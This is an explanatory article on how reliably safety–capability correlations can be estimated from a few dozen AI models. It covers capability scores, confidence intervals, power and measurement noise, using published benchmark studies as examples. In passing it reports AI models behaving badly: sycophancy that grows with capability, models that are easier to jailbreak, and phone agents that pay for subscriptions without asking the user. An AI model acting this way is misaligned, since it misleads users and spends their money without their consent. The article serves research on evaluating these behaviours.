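# How reliable are safety–capability correlations estimated from a few dozen AI models?

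## How a safety–capability correlation is computed and used

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Capability benchmarks cover skills such as factual knowledge, mathematics and coding. Safety benchmarks cover properties people want in a model however capable it is, such as refusing to help with a crime or treating groups of people alike. The two kinds of score are often correlated. For example, BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, includes a question about which of two people is strong, given only that a man and a woman go to the gym together. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy ranks models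 more like a reasoning test than like the other bias tests. Since BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure in a commercial model release, a buyer can easily mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

A safety–capability correlation measures how closely models' scores on a safety benchmark track their general capability. Researchers pick a set of models, the model panel, and give each one a capability score, a single number that summarises its general ability. They then correlate these scores with the models' scores on the safety benchmark, which gives a value between −1 and 1. Near 1, the more capable models almost always have better safety scores. Near 0, capability does not predict the safety ranking, and below 0 the more capable models tend to have worse safety scores.

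Researchers compute the correlation mainly because they worry about false progress. If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general ability, a developer can train a bigger model, do no safety work, and still report a safety improvement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) names this practice in its title. The correlation also informs decisions about what to study. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety problems that shrink as models improve can be left to capability researchers, so that scarce safety effort goes to the rest.

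A high correlation has several possible explanations. The safety benchmark may actually measure capability. Greater capability may also make models behave more safely. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-using agents on long tasks, reports that models that follow instructions better behave more safely, and suggests that this skill is part of the reason. Or both scores may rise because newer models have had more of everything, including safety training. A reader raised this last possibility in a comment on the post by adamk and colleagues, and added that anyone could lower a correlation by adding models that had received special safety treatment to the panel. adamk agreed that the correlation does not establish an intrinsic or causal link.

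### From benchmark scores to a capability score

Six invented models illustrate the whole calculation. Models A, B and C come from one developer, D and E from a second, and F from a third. Each has scores on three capability tests and one safety test, which measures the percentage of attacks that got the model to misbehave. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Capability rank | Successful attacks (%) | Safety score | Safety rank |
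|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 20 | 50 | −2.33 | 1 | 60 | 40 | 1 |
| B | 55 | 25 | 70 | −0.89 | 2 | 45 | 55 | 3 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 55 | −0.49 | 3 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 65 | 0.09 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 6 |
| E | 75 | 70 | 60 | 1.04 | 5 | 35 | 65 | 4 |
| F | 85 | 65 | 90 | 2.58 | 6 | 30 | 70 | 5 |

The three capability tests have different averages and spreads, so the first step is to standardise each score by subtracting the panel's mean on that test and dividing by the panel's standard deviation. The knowledge scores have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 13.2 (dividing the sum of squared deviations by six, not five), so A's 45 becomes (45 − 65)/13.2 = −1.51. A's maths and reading scores become −1.34 and −1.16. Standardised scores depend on the panel, so A's would be higher among weaker models even if its raw scores stayed the same.

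Next, combine the three into one. The simplest way is a plain average. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, do this with MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The common alternative is the first principal component. It is also a weighted sum of the standardised scores, but with weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible, under the rule that the squared weights add up to 1. For the six models the weights come out at 0.64 for knowledge, 0.57 for maths and 0.52 for reading. Knowledge weighs most because it agrees best with the other two (correlations of 0.88 and 0.73), while maths and reading agree less with each other (0.41). A's capability score is then

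0.64 × (−1.51) + 0.57 × (−1.34) + 0.52 × (−1.16) ≈ −2.33.

The averages put the six models in the same order as the component does. adamk expects the choice between averages and the component to make little difference to real results either. It can change a rank correlation only if two models swap places.

Analysts usually report the share of the benchmarks' total variance that the component accounts for. Three standardised tests have a total variance of 3, so the component, with a variance of 2.36, accounts for 79%. Real panels give similar figures. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found 79.4% for twelve benchmarks across 96 model configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method, factor analysis, and found 75% for ten benchmarks across 156 models.

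Shares like these make a single capability score reasonable, but the score misses a fifth or a quarter of the variation, some of which is real ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a one-number scale, cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics. This profile is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that a principal component doesn't account for variation specific to one benchmark, so the capability score fits the chosen benchmarks too closely. Kearns prefers factor analysis, which estimates the shared variation separately.

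The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because multiplying every weight by −1 gives an equally valid solution (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). Software may therefore produce a capability score that ranks the best model last. If the analyst doesn't notice, the reported safety–capability correlation will have the wrong sign.

### Orienting, ranking and correlating

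The safety test's scores also need to be reversed, because they measure the percentage of attacks that succeed. Subtracting that percentage from 100 gives a safety score where higher is safer, so A scores 40 and D scores 80.

Reversing a benchmark's score so that higher means safer can hide a decision about what counts as safe. Wang and colleagues reverse the score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, by subtracting the completed fraction of each task from 1. A model that attempts a harmful task and fails then scores as safe, which by itself pushes the correlation between safety and capability downwards.

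With both scores pointing the right way, rank the models on each and take the difference d between the two ranks. For A to F the differences are 0, −1, 1, −2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8. When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77,

where n is the number of models. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, computed on the scores themselves, is 0.73. Pearson measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman measures only how consistently one score rises with the other, so it can reach 1 on a curve, and one extreme model has less pull on it. That suits benchmark scores, where the step from 40 to 50 need not mean the same as the step from 80 to 90.

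### Taking capability out

A correlation describes the benchmark. Someone choosing a model has a different question: is this model safer than its ability would lead one to expect? A straight line through the six points gives the expectation:

predicted safety = 60 + 6.25 × capability score.

The line predicts a safety score of 60.6 for D, but D actually scores 80. Its residualized safety score is the actual score minus the predicted one, or +19.4. F scores 70 against a prediction of 76.1, so its residualized score is −6.1. B scores 55, which is 0.6 above its prediction. F scores 15 points higher than B on the raw test, but B ranks higher after the adjustment.

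D's residual of +19.4 may partly reflect its safety training, but it also includes luck in the test and any ability that the capability score missed. It also depends on which models are in the panel, because they determine the fitted line. Desai and colleagues did not remove capability in this way when they compared benchmarks, but they suggest it as future work. Zhu removes the effect of release date by regressing each benchmark on it. Release date alone accounts for about half the variance of the leading factor in Zhu's panel, so some of what is called general ability is hard to distinguish from how recently a model was released.

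Partial correlation applies the same subtraction to two scores at once. Suppose the six models take a second safety test, on which A to F rank 1, 4, 2, 3, 6 and 5. The two safety tests correlate at 0.60, which looks like decent evidence that they measure a common property. Yet each of them also correlates with capability at 0.77. Write a for the correlation between the two tests, and b and c for their correlations with capability. Then

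partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)),

which here is (0.600 − 0.595)/0.405, or about 0.01. Once capability is out, nothing remains of the agreement.

Wang and colleagues use a close variant on real models. They rank all three scores, regress the two of interest on the capability ranks, and take the Spearman correlation of the residuals. After this adjustment, AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) still correlate at 0.72 across 19 models, so a shared dependence on MMLU and GPQA does not explain their agreement. The obvious explanation is that both tests score compliance with harmful requests. However, the adjustment covers only what MMLU and GPQA measure, and neither exam involves tool use or planning, which an agent needs to carry out a harmful task.

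### Describing a panel and inferring beyond it

The correlation of ρ = 0.77 describes models A to F. This description needs no theory of sampling, just as a class's average mark on a test needs none. It can be enough for some purposes. For example, a company choosing among only these six models can use it directly. Wang and colleagues label several of their correlations as descriptions of a fixed set of models, and Zhu limits the conclusions to the configurations in the data.

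Most uses of the correlation also make a claim about models outside the panel, such as that a benchmark is "really a capability test" or that the next generation of models will fix a safety problem unaided. Published wording easily shifts from describing the tested models to making claims about models in general. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will choose to use dangerous tools, found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating based on users' votes, and concluded that general capability is "decoupled" from safety propensity. This is a fair description of the tested models on that rating, but extending it to AI models in general requires an argument that the tested models represent the others.

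Such arguments usually take the form of a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that, if repeated on many fresh panels, would capture the value for the whole population a stated share of the time (normally 95%). For ρ = 0.77 and six models, the usual approximation gives roughly −0.1 to 0.97. Even this range depends on treating the six as independent draws from some population of models, which they are not. A, B and C form a model family, a group of models that share a developer, base model or training recipe, and they may resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with capability. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models belong to 31 families, account for this by resampling whole families when they calculate their intervals.

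Generalizing to future models is even harder, because nobody can sample them. adamk and colleagues do not claim that a correlation will persist in more capable models or under new safety techniques. They mention that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, appeared to track scale less closely among weaker models than they do now. An interval computed from today's panel of models does not account for such a shift.

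Conclusions about models outside the panel are fragile for four reasons. First, when the panel is small, a single model can change the correlation substantially. Dropping A lowers ρ from 0.77 to 0.60, and dropping D instead raises it to 0.90. Second, scores are noisy because a finite set of questions gives only an estimate of a model's ability, and this error carries over into both correlations and residuals. Third, related models provide partly overlapping evidence, so a panel of thirty may be worth far fewer independent models. Fourth, the relation may be curved, with safety rising alongside capability up to some level and then flattening or falling. The result would then depend on which part of the capability range the panel covers.

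## What one panel of models can show

The practice of checking safety benchmarks against capability dates to 2024, when Ren and colleagues ran dozens of benchmarks on one set of models and recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. Their main panel has 26 chat models, which are trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which lack that training. All the models have downloadable weights, and the chat models range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters.

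The capability score is the first principal component of twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, two sets of maths problems and several tests of common sense. It accounts for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. Ren and colleagues use Spearman correlations and treat anything under 0.40 as low. They set no threshold for "high", but for comparison they report that the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, and that the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 0.815.

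By these standards, around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. MT-Bench, which grades conversations, correlates with the capability score at 0.787, and TruthfulQA at 0.812. Scores on jailbreak tests have a slight negative correlation with capability, and scores for avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's own opinion back) have a strong one, at −0.668. Ren and colleagues also correlate the safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, and get similar numbers (0.798 for MT-Bench). But those come from 21 of the same 26 models, so they are not a second sample.

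The paper reports every correlation to a tenth of a percentage point but gives no confidence intervals or p-values. Readers can calculate approximate intervals from just the correlation and the number of models.

### An interval for a rank correlation

Sampling error in a correlation is lopsided. An estimate of 0.90 can be too low by at most 0.10, but it can be too high by much more. The statistician R. A. Fisher dealt with this in the 1920s by converting the correlation to another scale:

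z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

The Fisher transformation, z = arctanh(r), stretches the correlation scale near −1 and 1. In a large sample, the variance of a Pearson correlation r is about (1 − r²)²/n, and the slope of z with respect to r is 1/(1 − r²). Multiplying the variance by the square of the slope gives about 1/n, so the standard error of z doesn't depend on the size of the correlation. With a small-sample adjustment, that standard error is 1/√(n − 3).

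Spearman correlations vary a little more from sample to sample. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, propose this standard error for them:

standard error of z = √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)).

In their simulations with samples of 20 to 200, intervals built this way contained the true value about 95% of the time for correlations up to 0.9.

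A correlation of exactly 0.40 on 26 models has a z of 0.424, with a standard error of √(1.08/23) = 0.217. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for z from −0.001 to 0.848. Converting back with ρ = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) gives an interval for the correlation from 0.00 to 0.69.

So a benchmark whose measured correlation with capability is right at the cutoff for "low" could have a true correlation of zero, or one as high as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. This range is a best case, because the formula treats the 26 models as independent draws, but eight of them are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

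### Which verdicts survive

The table applies the formula to some of the chat-model correlations that Ren and colleagues published. The calibration row uses MMLU accuracy instead of the capability score, as they do.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Published ρ | Approximate 95% interval | Published reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long passages | 0.888 | 0.73 to 0.96 | High |
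| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 0.812 | 0.58 to 0.92 | High |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.787 | 0.53 to 0.91 | High |
| AdvGLUE++ | Language tasks with altered wording | 0.458 | 0.07 to 0.73 | High |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.332 | −0.07 to 0.64 | Low |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.285 | −0.12 to 0.61 | Low |
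| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.201 | −0.21 to 0.55 | Low |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts people wrote to defeat refusals | −0.314 | −0.63 to 0.09 | Low |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventures | −0.499 | −0.75 to −0.11 | Low |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.668 | −0.85 to −0.34 | Worsens with capability |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 | −0.95 to −0.70 | Worsens with capability |

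The strong correlations hold up, at least for models like these. The intervals for MT-Bench, TruthfulQA, QuALITY and GPQA lie entirely above 0.40, so sampling error among 26 independent models would not make any of them a weakly correlated benchmark. Researchers have used GPQA, which has a correlation of 0.777, to study how people might supervise models that know more than they do. The intervals for sycophancy and weapons knowledge lie entirely below zero. The negative correlation for weapons knowledge is unsurprising, because WMDP is a knowledge test with its score reversed.

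The data do not support finer comparisons. Ren and colleagues call MT-Bench highly correlated even by the standards of capability benchmarks, but the interval for its correlation includes 0.675, the value they compare against. They also list AdvGLUE++ with the benchmarks that track capability closely, though its correlation could be close to zero.

The "low" verdicts are uncertain. For CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval and calibration error, the intervals run from slightly negative to well above 0.50, so these benchmarks may be nearly unrelated to capability, as the paper suggests, or moderately correlated with it.

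The interval for the jailbreak result, −0.63 to 0.09, excludes any sizeable positive correlation, which is reassuring if the worry is that a developer could raise the score just by building a more capable model. But it doesn't show that resistance to jailbreaks is unrelated to capability. The true correlation could be as negative as −0.63, which is close to the estimate for sycophancy (the 27 base models in fact gave −0.792). A low positive correlation and a strongly negative one both fall under 0.40, but they call for quite different responses, because a strongly negative one means that more capable models tend to be easier to jailbreak.

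With 26 models, the formula gives an interval that includes 0.40 for any estimated correlation between about 0.01 and 0.71, so an estimate in this range doesn't show whether the true correlation is above or below 0.40. The estimate for Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, falls in this range at 0.621. Its interval would be even wider than the formula gives for 26 models, because some of the chat models were missing from the ranking.

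The 5% significance cut-off for a correlation on 26 models is about 0.39, which happens to be almost the same as Ren and colleagues' 0.40 cut-off for "low". So for positive correlations on this panel, "low" means nearly the same as "not significantly different from zero", and the two are easy to confuse. On a panel of 200 models, a correlation of 0.30 would still be low but highly significant.

### Eight phone agents

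Many panels in 2026 are smaller than the one from 2024. Wang and colleagues use about twenty models for most comparisons and only five for one check, which they call inconclusive. *LPS-Bench* describes capability and safety as positively correlated across 13 agents, but its main text gives no coefficient. *RSI Arena* (2026) compares benchmark scores with people's ratings for ten models. It marks the range of correlations that chance alone could produce with so few models, from −0.65 to 0.65.

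In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an even smaller panel of eight AI agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments from real phone sessions where the next action determines whether the session stays safe. In one, the user has asked for a song and the app shows a page that requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscribe button. An agent may also do neither, for instance by tapping somewhere irrelevant, which causes no harm but isn't evidence of good judgment.

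Tang and colleagues measure how often each agent takes any relevant action and how often those actions are safe. They then correlate both rates with the agent's success rate on ordinary phone tasks. The Pearson correlation is 0.906 for taking relevant action but only 0.239 for acting safely. They conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices.

They give no interval for either correlation. With eight agents, the standard error of Fisher's z is 1/√5 = 0.447. For 0.906 the interval is 0.56 to 0.98, so the relation is clearly positive. For 0.239 it is −0.56 to 0.81, so the relation could be anything from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive. Both intervals are rough. Bonett and Wright repeat earlier advice to use Fisher's method for Pearson correlations only with 25 or more observations.

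The two intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.81, and it is tempting to infer that the two correlations might be equal. That doesn't follow. Both correlations come from the same eight agents and the same ability scores, so their errors are related. When the two outcomes themselves go together, an unusual set of agents tends to push both correlations the same way, and the gap between them is then steadier than either one alone. A test of the gap has to take account of this. Williams's test does so with a third correlation, the one between the two outcomes:

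t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r₃) / (2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₃)³)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations under comparison, r₃ is the correlation between the two outcomes, m is the average of r₁ and r₂, and D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₃² + 2r₁r₂r₃. The published scores for the eight agents give r₃ = 0.51 and D = 0.083, so t is about 4.2 with n − 3 = 5 degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.009. Despite the overlapping intervals, the test finds a difference.

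However, this difference depends on one agent. AutoGLM 9B succeeds on 26.7% of ordinary tasks, while the other seven range from 47.9% to 62.9%. It seldom does anything relevant, but when it does, it chooses safely two times in three, which puts it in the middle of the safety ranking. Without AutoGLM, the first correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.79 and the second rises from 0.24 to 0.71, and the difference between them is far from significant (Williams's test, t = 0.6). Rank correlations are also closer together, at 0.83 and 0.61, even with all eight agents included. The gap between 0.91 and 0.24 is a fair summary of these eight agents but poor evidence about phone agents in general.

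Tang and colleagues have better evidence for their main point. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 have nearly the same success rate on ordinary tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but 88.0% of Claude's relevant actions are safe, compared with 31.4% of MobileAgent's. This pair is enough to show that agents with similar ability can have very different judgment. Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots from 200 cases. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the average rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, so the agents looked less harmful because they were less able. This finding comes from changing the agents' input, not from a correlation across eight points.

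The same caution applies to comparing correlations in larger panels. Ren and colleagues compare how strongly AdvGLUE++ (0.458) and the ordinary language tasks it is based on (0.617) correlate with capability, to see whether the altered wording makes the benchmark less of a capability test. Testing whether the first correlation is really lower also requires the correlation between the two sets of scores across the 26 models.

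### How many models would be enough?

Statistical power is the probability that a test will produce a significant result when a real correlation of a given size exists. With 26 independent models, power is about 53% if the true correlation is 0.40 and about 32% if it is 0.30. With eight models and a true correlation of 0.40, it is about 16%.

*Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, includes a rule that 8/r² observations give at least 80% power to detect a Pearson correlation of r. By this rule, detecting a correlation of 0.40 takes 50 models, and detecting one of 0.30 takes 89. A panel of 26 models is enough only if the true correlation is about 0.55 or more.

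Low power also distorts significant results. With 26 models, a positive estimate must be at least 0.39 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.20, every significant positive estimate is nearly double that or more. Estimates can also have the wrong sign. *Improving the stability of bivariate correlations using informative Bayesian priors* (2023), a simulation study, finds that 95% of estimates have the right sign only once the sample reaches 66 for a true correlation of 0.20, or 269 for 0.10. By Fisher's approximation, a panel of 26 would get the sign of a 0.20 correlation wrong about one time in six, and a panel of eight about one time in three.

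Detecting a correlation is easier than estimating its size precisely. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) describe a correlation between two personality scales that fell from 0.69 with 20 participants to 0.26 with 274. To find out when estimates stop drifting, they simulated 100,000 samples for each of several true correlations and recalculated the estimate after every new observation from the 20th to the 1,000th. They counted an estimate as stable once it stayed within a chosen distance of the true correlation for the rest of the sample.

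If 80% of the simulated samples must settle within 0.10 of the true correlation, a true correlation of 0.40 takes 181 observations and one of 0.70 takes 65. They generally advise aiming for about 250 in personality research, where correlations are mostly small. Schönbrodt later posted corrected code in *corEvol*, under the name nicebread, and explained that a misplaced parenthesis had made the program measure the 0.10 distance in ordinary correlation units instead of the Fisher's z units described in the paper. The published figures are right for ordinary units. On the z scale, a sample needs about 260 observations whatever the true correlation.

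No panel in this literature comes near 181 independent models, and that many may not exist. But the requirement depends heavily on how much error is tolerable. If an error of up to 0.20 is acceptable, Schönbrodt and Perugini's figure drops to 43 for a true correlation of 0.40 and to 20 for 0.70. A panel of 26 is therefore enough to distinguish a benchmark that tracks capability closely from one that doesn't track it at all, but not to rank a dozen benchmarks.

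### Dozens of benchmarks on one panel

Ren and colleagues list 113 correlations for the chat models, counting subsets and alternative metrics. If all the true correlations were zero, about five would still reach 0.40 or −0.40 by chance. In fact 54 do, so chance cannot explain the main finding that scores on many safety benchmarks rise or fall with capability.

Chance could explain some of the individual entries. Thirteen of the 54 are between 0.40 and 0.50 in size, including those for MoralChoice (a test of moral decisions) and two of the three MACHIAVELLI scores. The Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of tests by dividing the 5% significance threshold by it. With 113 tests on 26 models, a correlation must then be about 0.64 or larger in size. The correlations for MT-Bench, TruthfulQA, GPQA, QuALITY, sycophancy and WMDP meet this threshold, but those for Chatbot Arena and MACHIAVELLI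 do not. The correction is stricter than necessary because many of the 113 tests overlap, but the results that pass it are the safest to quote.

The overlap also makes agreement among the correlations weaker evidence than it appears. Of the 113 correlations, 28 come from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that Ren and colleagues tried in four ways and broke down by topic. All but one of the 28 are negative, but they all use the same 26 models and the same capability scores. If the more capable models in this panel happened to have had lighter safety training, that would push all 28 correlations in the same direction. Adding benchmarks reduces the error from the choice of questions but not the error from the choice of models.

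Sampling error misleads more when researchers pick out the extreme correlations. Ren and colleagues encourage researchers to design benchmarks that do not correlate with capability, and an obvious way to find one is to try many and keep the one with the lowest correlation. Suppose that twenty benchmarks all have a true correlation of 0.40 and that their sampling errors are independent. On 26 models, the lowest estimate would typically be about 0.02 and the highest about 0.68. One benchmark would look unrelated to capability and another would look like a capability test, though their true correlations are the same. The lowest correlation in a long list therefore needs to be checked on a new panel of models before anyone relies on it.

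Larger studies make even more comparisons. Desai and colleagues tested 56 benchmarks, which make 1,540 possible pairs. Even if no two benchmarks were related, about 77 of those pairs would correlate significantly by chance at the 5% level. Desai and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing groups of correlations. On average, benchmarks meant to measure the same capability correlate more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property, and this result doesn't depend on any single pair.

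### When no correlation turns up

A benchmark designer usually hopes for a correlation near zero. With few models, almost any modest correlation fails to reach statistical significance, so the fewer models a study includes, the more easily its benchmark passes as independent of capability.

*PropensityBench* supports its claim of decoupling with a correlation of 0.10, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of models in the panel. The study would need at least 40 independent models for the 95% interval around 0.10 to stay below 0.40, and at least 91 for it to stay below 0.30.

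Showing that a correlation is negligible requires an equivalence test. The researcher chooses the largest correlation that would still count as negligible, then checks whether the data rule out a stronger one, positive or negative. The data do so if the 90% confidence interval for the correlation lies entirely within the chosen bounds.

*IatroBench* (2026), which studies what language models leave out of clinical answers, reports that it could establish neither the presence nor the absence of a relation between how intensively models were trained for safety and the decoupling gap, one of the benchmark's measures. It ranked five models by the intensity of their developers' safety training and correlated that ranking with the gap. The correlation was 0.10, far from significant. The equivalence test, with bounds of −0.30 and 0.30, also failed because the 90% interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85.

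Even with 26 models, an estimate would have to fall between about −0.08 and 0.08 to pass the same test with bounds of −0.40 and 0.40, and none of the correlations in the table above is that close to zero. With the tighter bounds that *IatroBench* used, no estimate from 26 models could pass, because even an estimate of exactly zero would need at least 32 independent models. Ren and colleagues' bias and calibration benchmarks may well be uncorrelated with capability, but their panel was too small to show it.

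## What noise in the capability score does to correlations and adjustments

A confidence interval for a safety–capability correlation accounts for chance in which models were sampled, but it treats each model's scores as exact. The same model would get a somewhat different capability score with other questions, another prompt or other benchmarks. These errors pull the correlation towards zero and mean that adjusting for capability removes only part of its influence, and adding more models fixes neither problem.

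### Why noise weakens a correlation

The classical error model treats the measured capability score X as true capability C plus an error u:

X = C + u.

It assumes that u averages zero and has nothing to do with C, with the safety score or with the safety score's own error. The variances then add up, and the reliability is the share that comes from true capability:

λ = Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(u)).

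If C has a variance of 1 and u has a variance of 0.25, then λ = 1/1.25 = 0.8.

The safety score also has a true part, an error and a reliability. A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Errors unrelated to everything else add nothing to the covariance, but they do make both standard deviations larger, by a factor of 1/√λ each. So

observed correlation = true correlation × √(λ of capability × λ of safety).

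Noise in the scores weakens the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation. If both scores have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.80 appears as 0.64, and one of 0.48 appears as 0.38, which is "low" by the 0.40 cut-off that Ren and colleagues used. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a classic textbook, notes that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen" the gap between the true and observed correlations.

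Noise also flattens the regression line that predicts safety from capability. The slope of that line is the covariance divided by the variance of X. Noise leaves the covariance alone and multiplies the variance by 1/λ, so

observed slope = true slope × λ.

This is errors-in-variables bias. It arises because the models with the highest measured capability scores have, on average, had some good luck and are less capable than their scores suggest. Their safety scores therefore rise by less than the measured difference in capability would imply. Noise in the safety score scatters the points further from the line but doesn't bias the slope.

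### What an adjustment leaves behind

A line that is too flat subtracts too little, so a residualized safety score still contains some capability. Suppose that safety and true capability both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8. Then

S = 0.8C + e,

where e is the part of safety that has nothing to do with capability. The fitted slope is 0.8λ, and the residual is

S − 0.8λX = 0.8(1 − λ)C + e − 0.8λu.

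The first term on the right is the capability that the adjustment missed. The residual's correlation with true capability works out at

0.8(1 − λ) / √(1 − 0.64λ),

which is 0.23 for λ = 0.8 and 0.41 for λ = 0.6. When λ is 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average in capability gets an undeserved bonus of about a third of a standard deviation in "capability-adjusted" safety.

An analyst cannot detect this problem by correlating the residuals with the measured capability score X, because regression always makes that correlation zero.

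Partial correlations have the same problem. Take two safety tests that each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and have nothing else in common. They correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their partial correlation given true capability is zero. But each correlates with the measured score at only 0.8√λ, so the partial correlation that the analyst calculates is

0.64(1 − λ) / (1 − 0.64λ).

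| Reliability λ of the capability score | Observed safety–capability correlation (true value 0.80) | Residual's correlation with true capability (should be 0) | Partial correlation of the two safety tests (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

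At λ = 0.8, noise in the capability score makes the observed correlation only 10% too small. But if two tests are related only through capability, adjusting for that noisy score leaves a partial correlation of 0.26 between them instead of zero.

Controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder removes only part of the confounder's effect, a problem epidemiologists call residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Across 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the noisy control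 left a spurious correlation 92% of the time.

More data makes the mistake more likely, because the bias stays the same while the standard error shrinks. By Fisher's approximation, the table's partial correlation of 0.26 would be significant at the 5% level about 24% of the time with 26 independent models, 75% with 100 and 96% with 200. Those figures depend on the strong correlations in the example. For correlations of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 7% with 30 observations. For correlations of 0.2 and reliabilities of 0.4, the rate is 76% with 30,000 observations. So in a small panel with moderate correlations, the choice of models is usually a bigger worry than noise in the control.

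### How noisy capability scores are

The reliability of a capability score depends on what counts as error. The narrowest answer counts only the luck of which questions are on the test. To estimate it, split the questions at random into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. That gives the reliability of a test half as long. The Spearman–Brown formula converts a correlation r between halves to the reliability of the whole test:

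λ = 2r / (1 + r).

Wang and colleagues randomly split their benchmarks in half 50 times and averaged the results. The two halves of MMLU correlated at 0.93, which gives the full test a reliability of 0.96. Reliability was 0.97 for GPQA and 0.96 for AgentHarm, and no test with many questions was below 0.96. Noise does little damage at that level of reliability, as the second row of the table shows.

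These figures apply to a panel of models with a wide range of ability. The typical standard error of an MMLU score in the study was 1.6 percentage points, while the models' scores had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. If the panel held only models of similar ability, with a true standard deviation of 3 points, the same standard error would give λ = 9/(9 + 2.56) = 0.78. So a reliability estimated on a broad panel doesn't apply to comparisons among leading models.

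Split halves also miss anything that affects a whole run, because both halves come from the same run. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, so they could not estimate how much scores would change on a rerun. Prompt settings alone can change scores a great deal. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested small language models on 2,365 school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples and lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. On a test that long, question sampling contributes at most about one point to each score's standard error, too little to explain this swing. The Llama model's drop disappeared when the examples were given as earlier turns of a chat, so it had more to do with the prompt's layout than with the model's ability in science.

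A broader answer also counts whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. If "capability" means the ability that many benchmarks share, then MMLU's particular mix of subjects is a source of error, even with unlimited questions. The Spearman–Brown formula extends to k benchmarks with an average correlation of r between them:

λ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. At that level, a single benchmark has a reliability of 0.68, an average of two has 0.81, and an average of all twelve has 0.96. Two benchmarks are therefore a weak basis for an adjustment, however many questions they contain.

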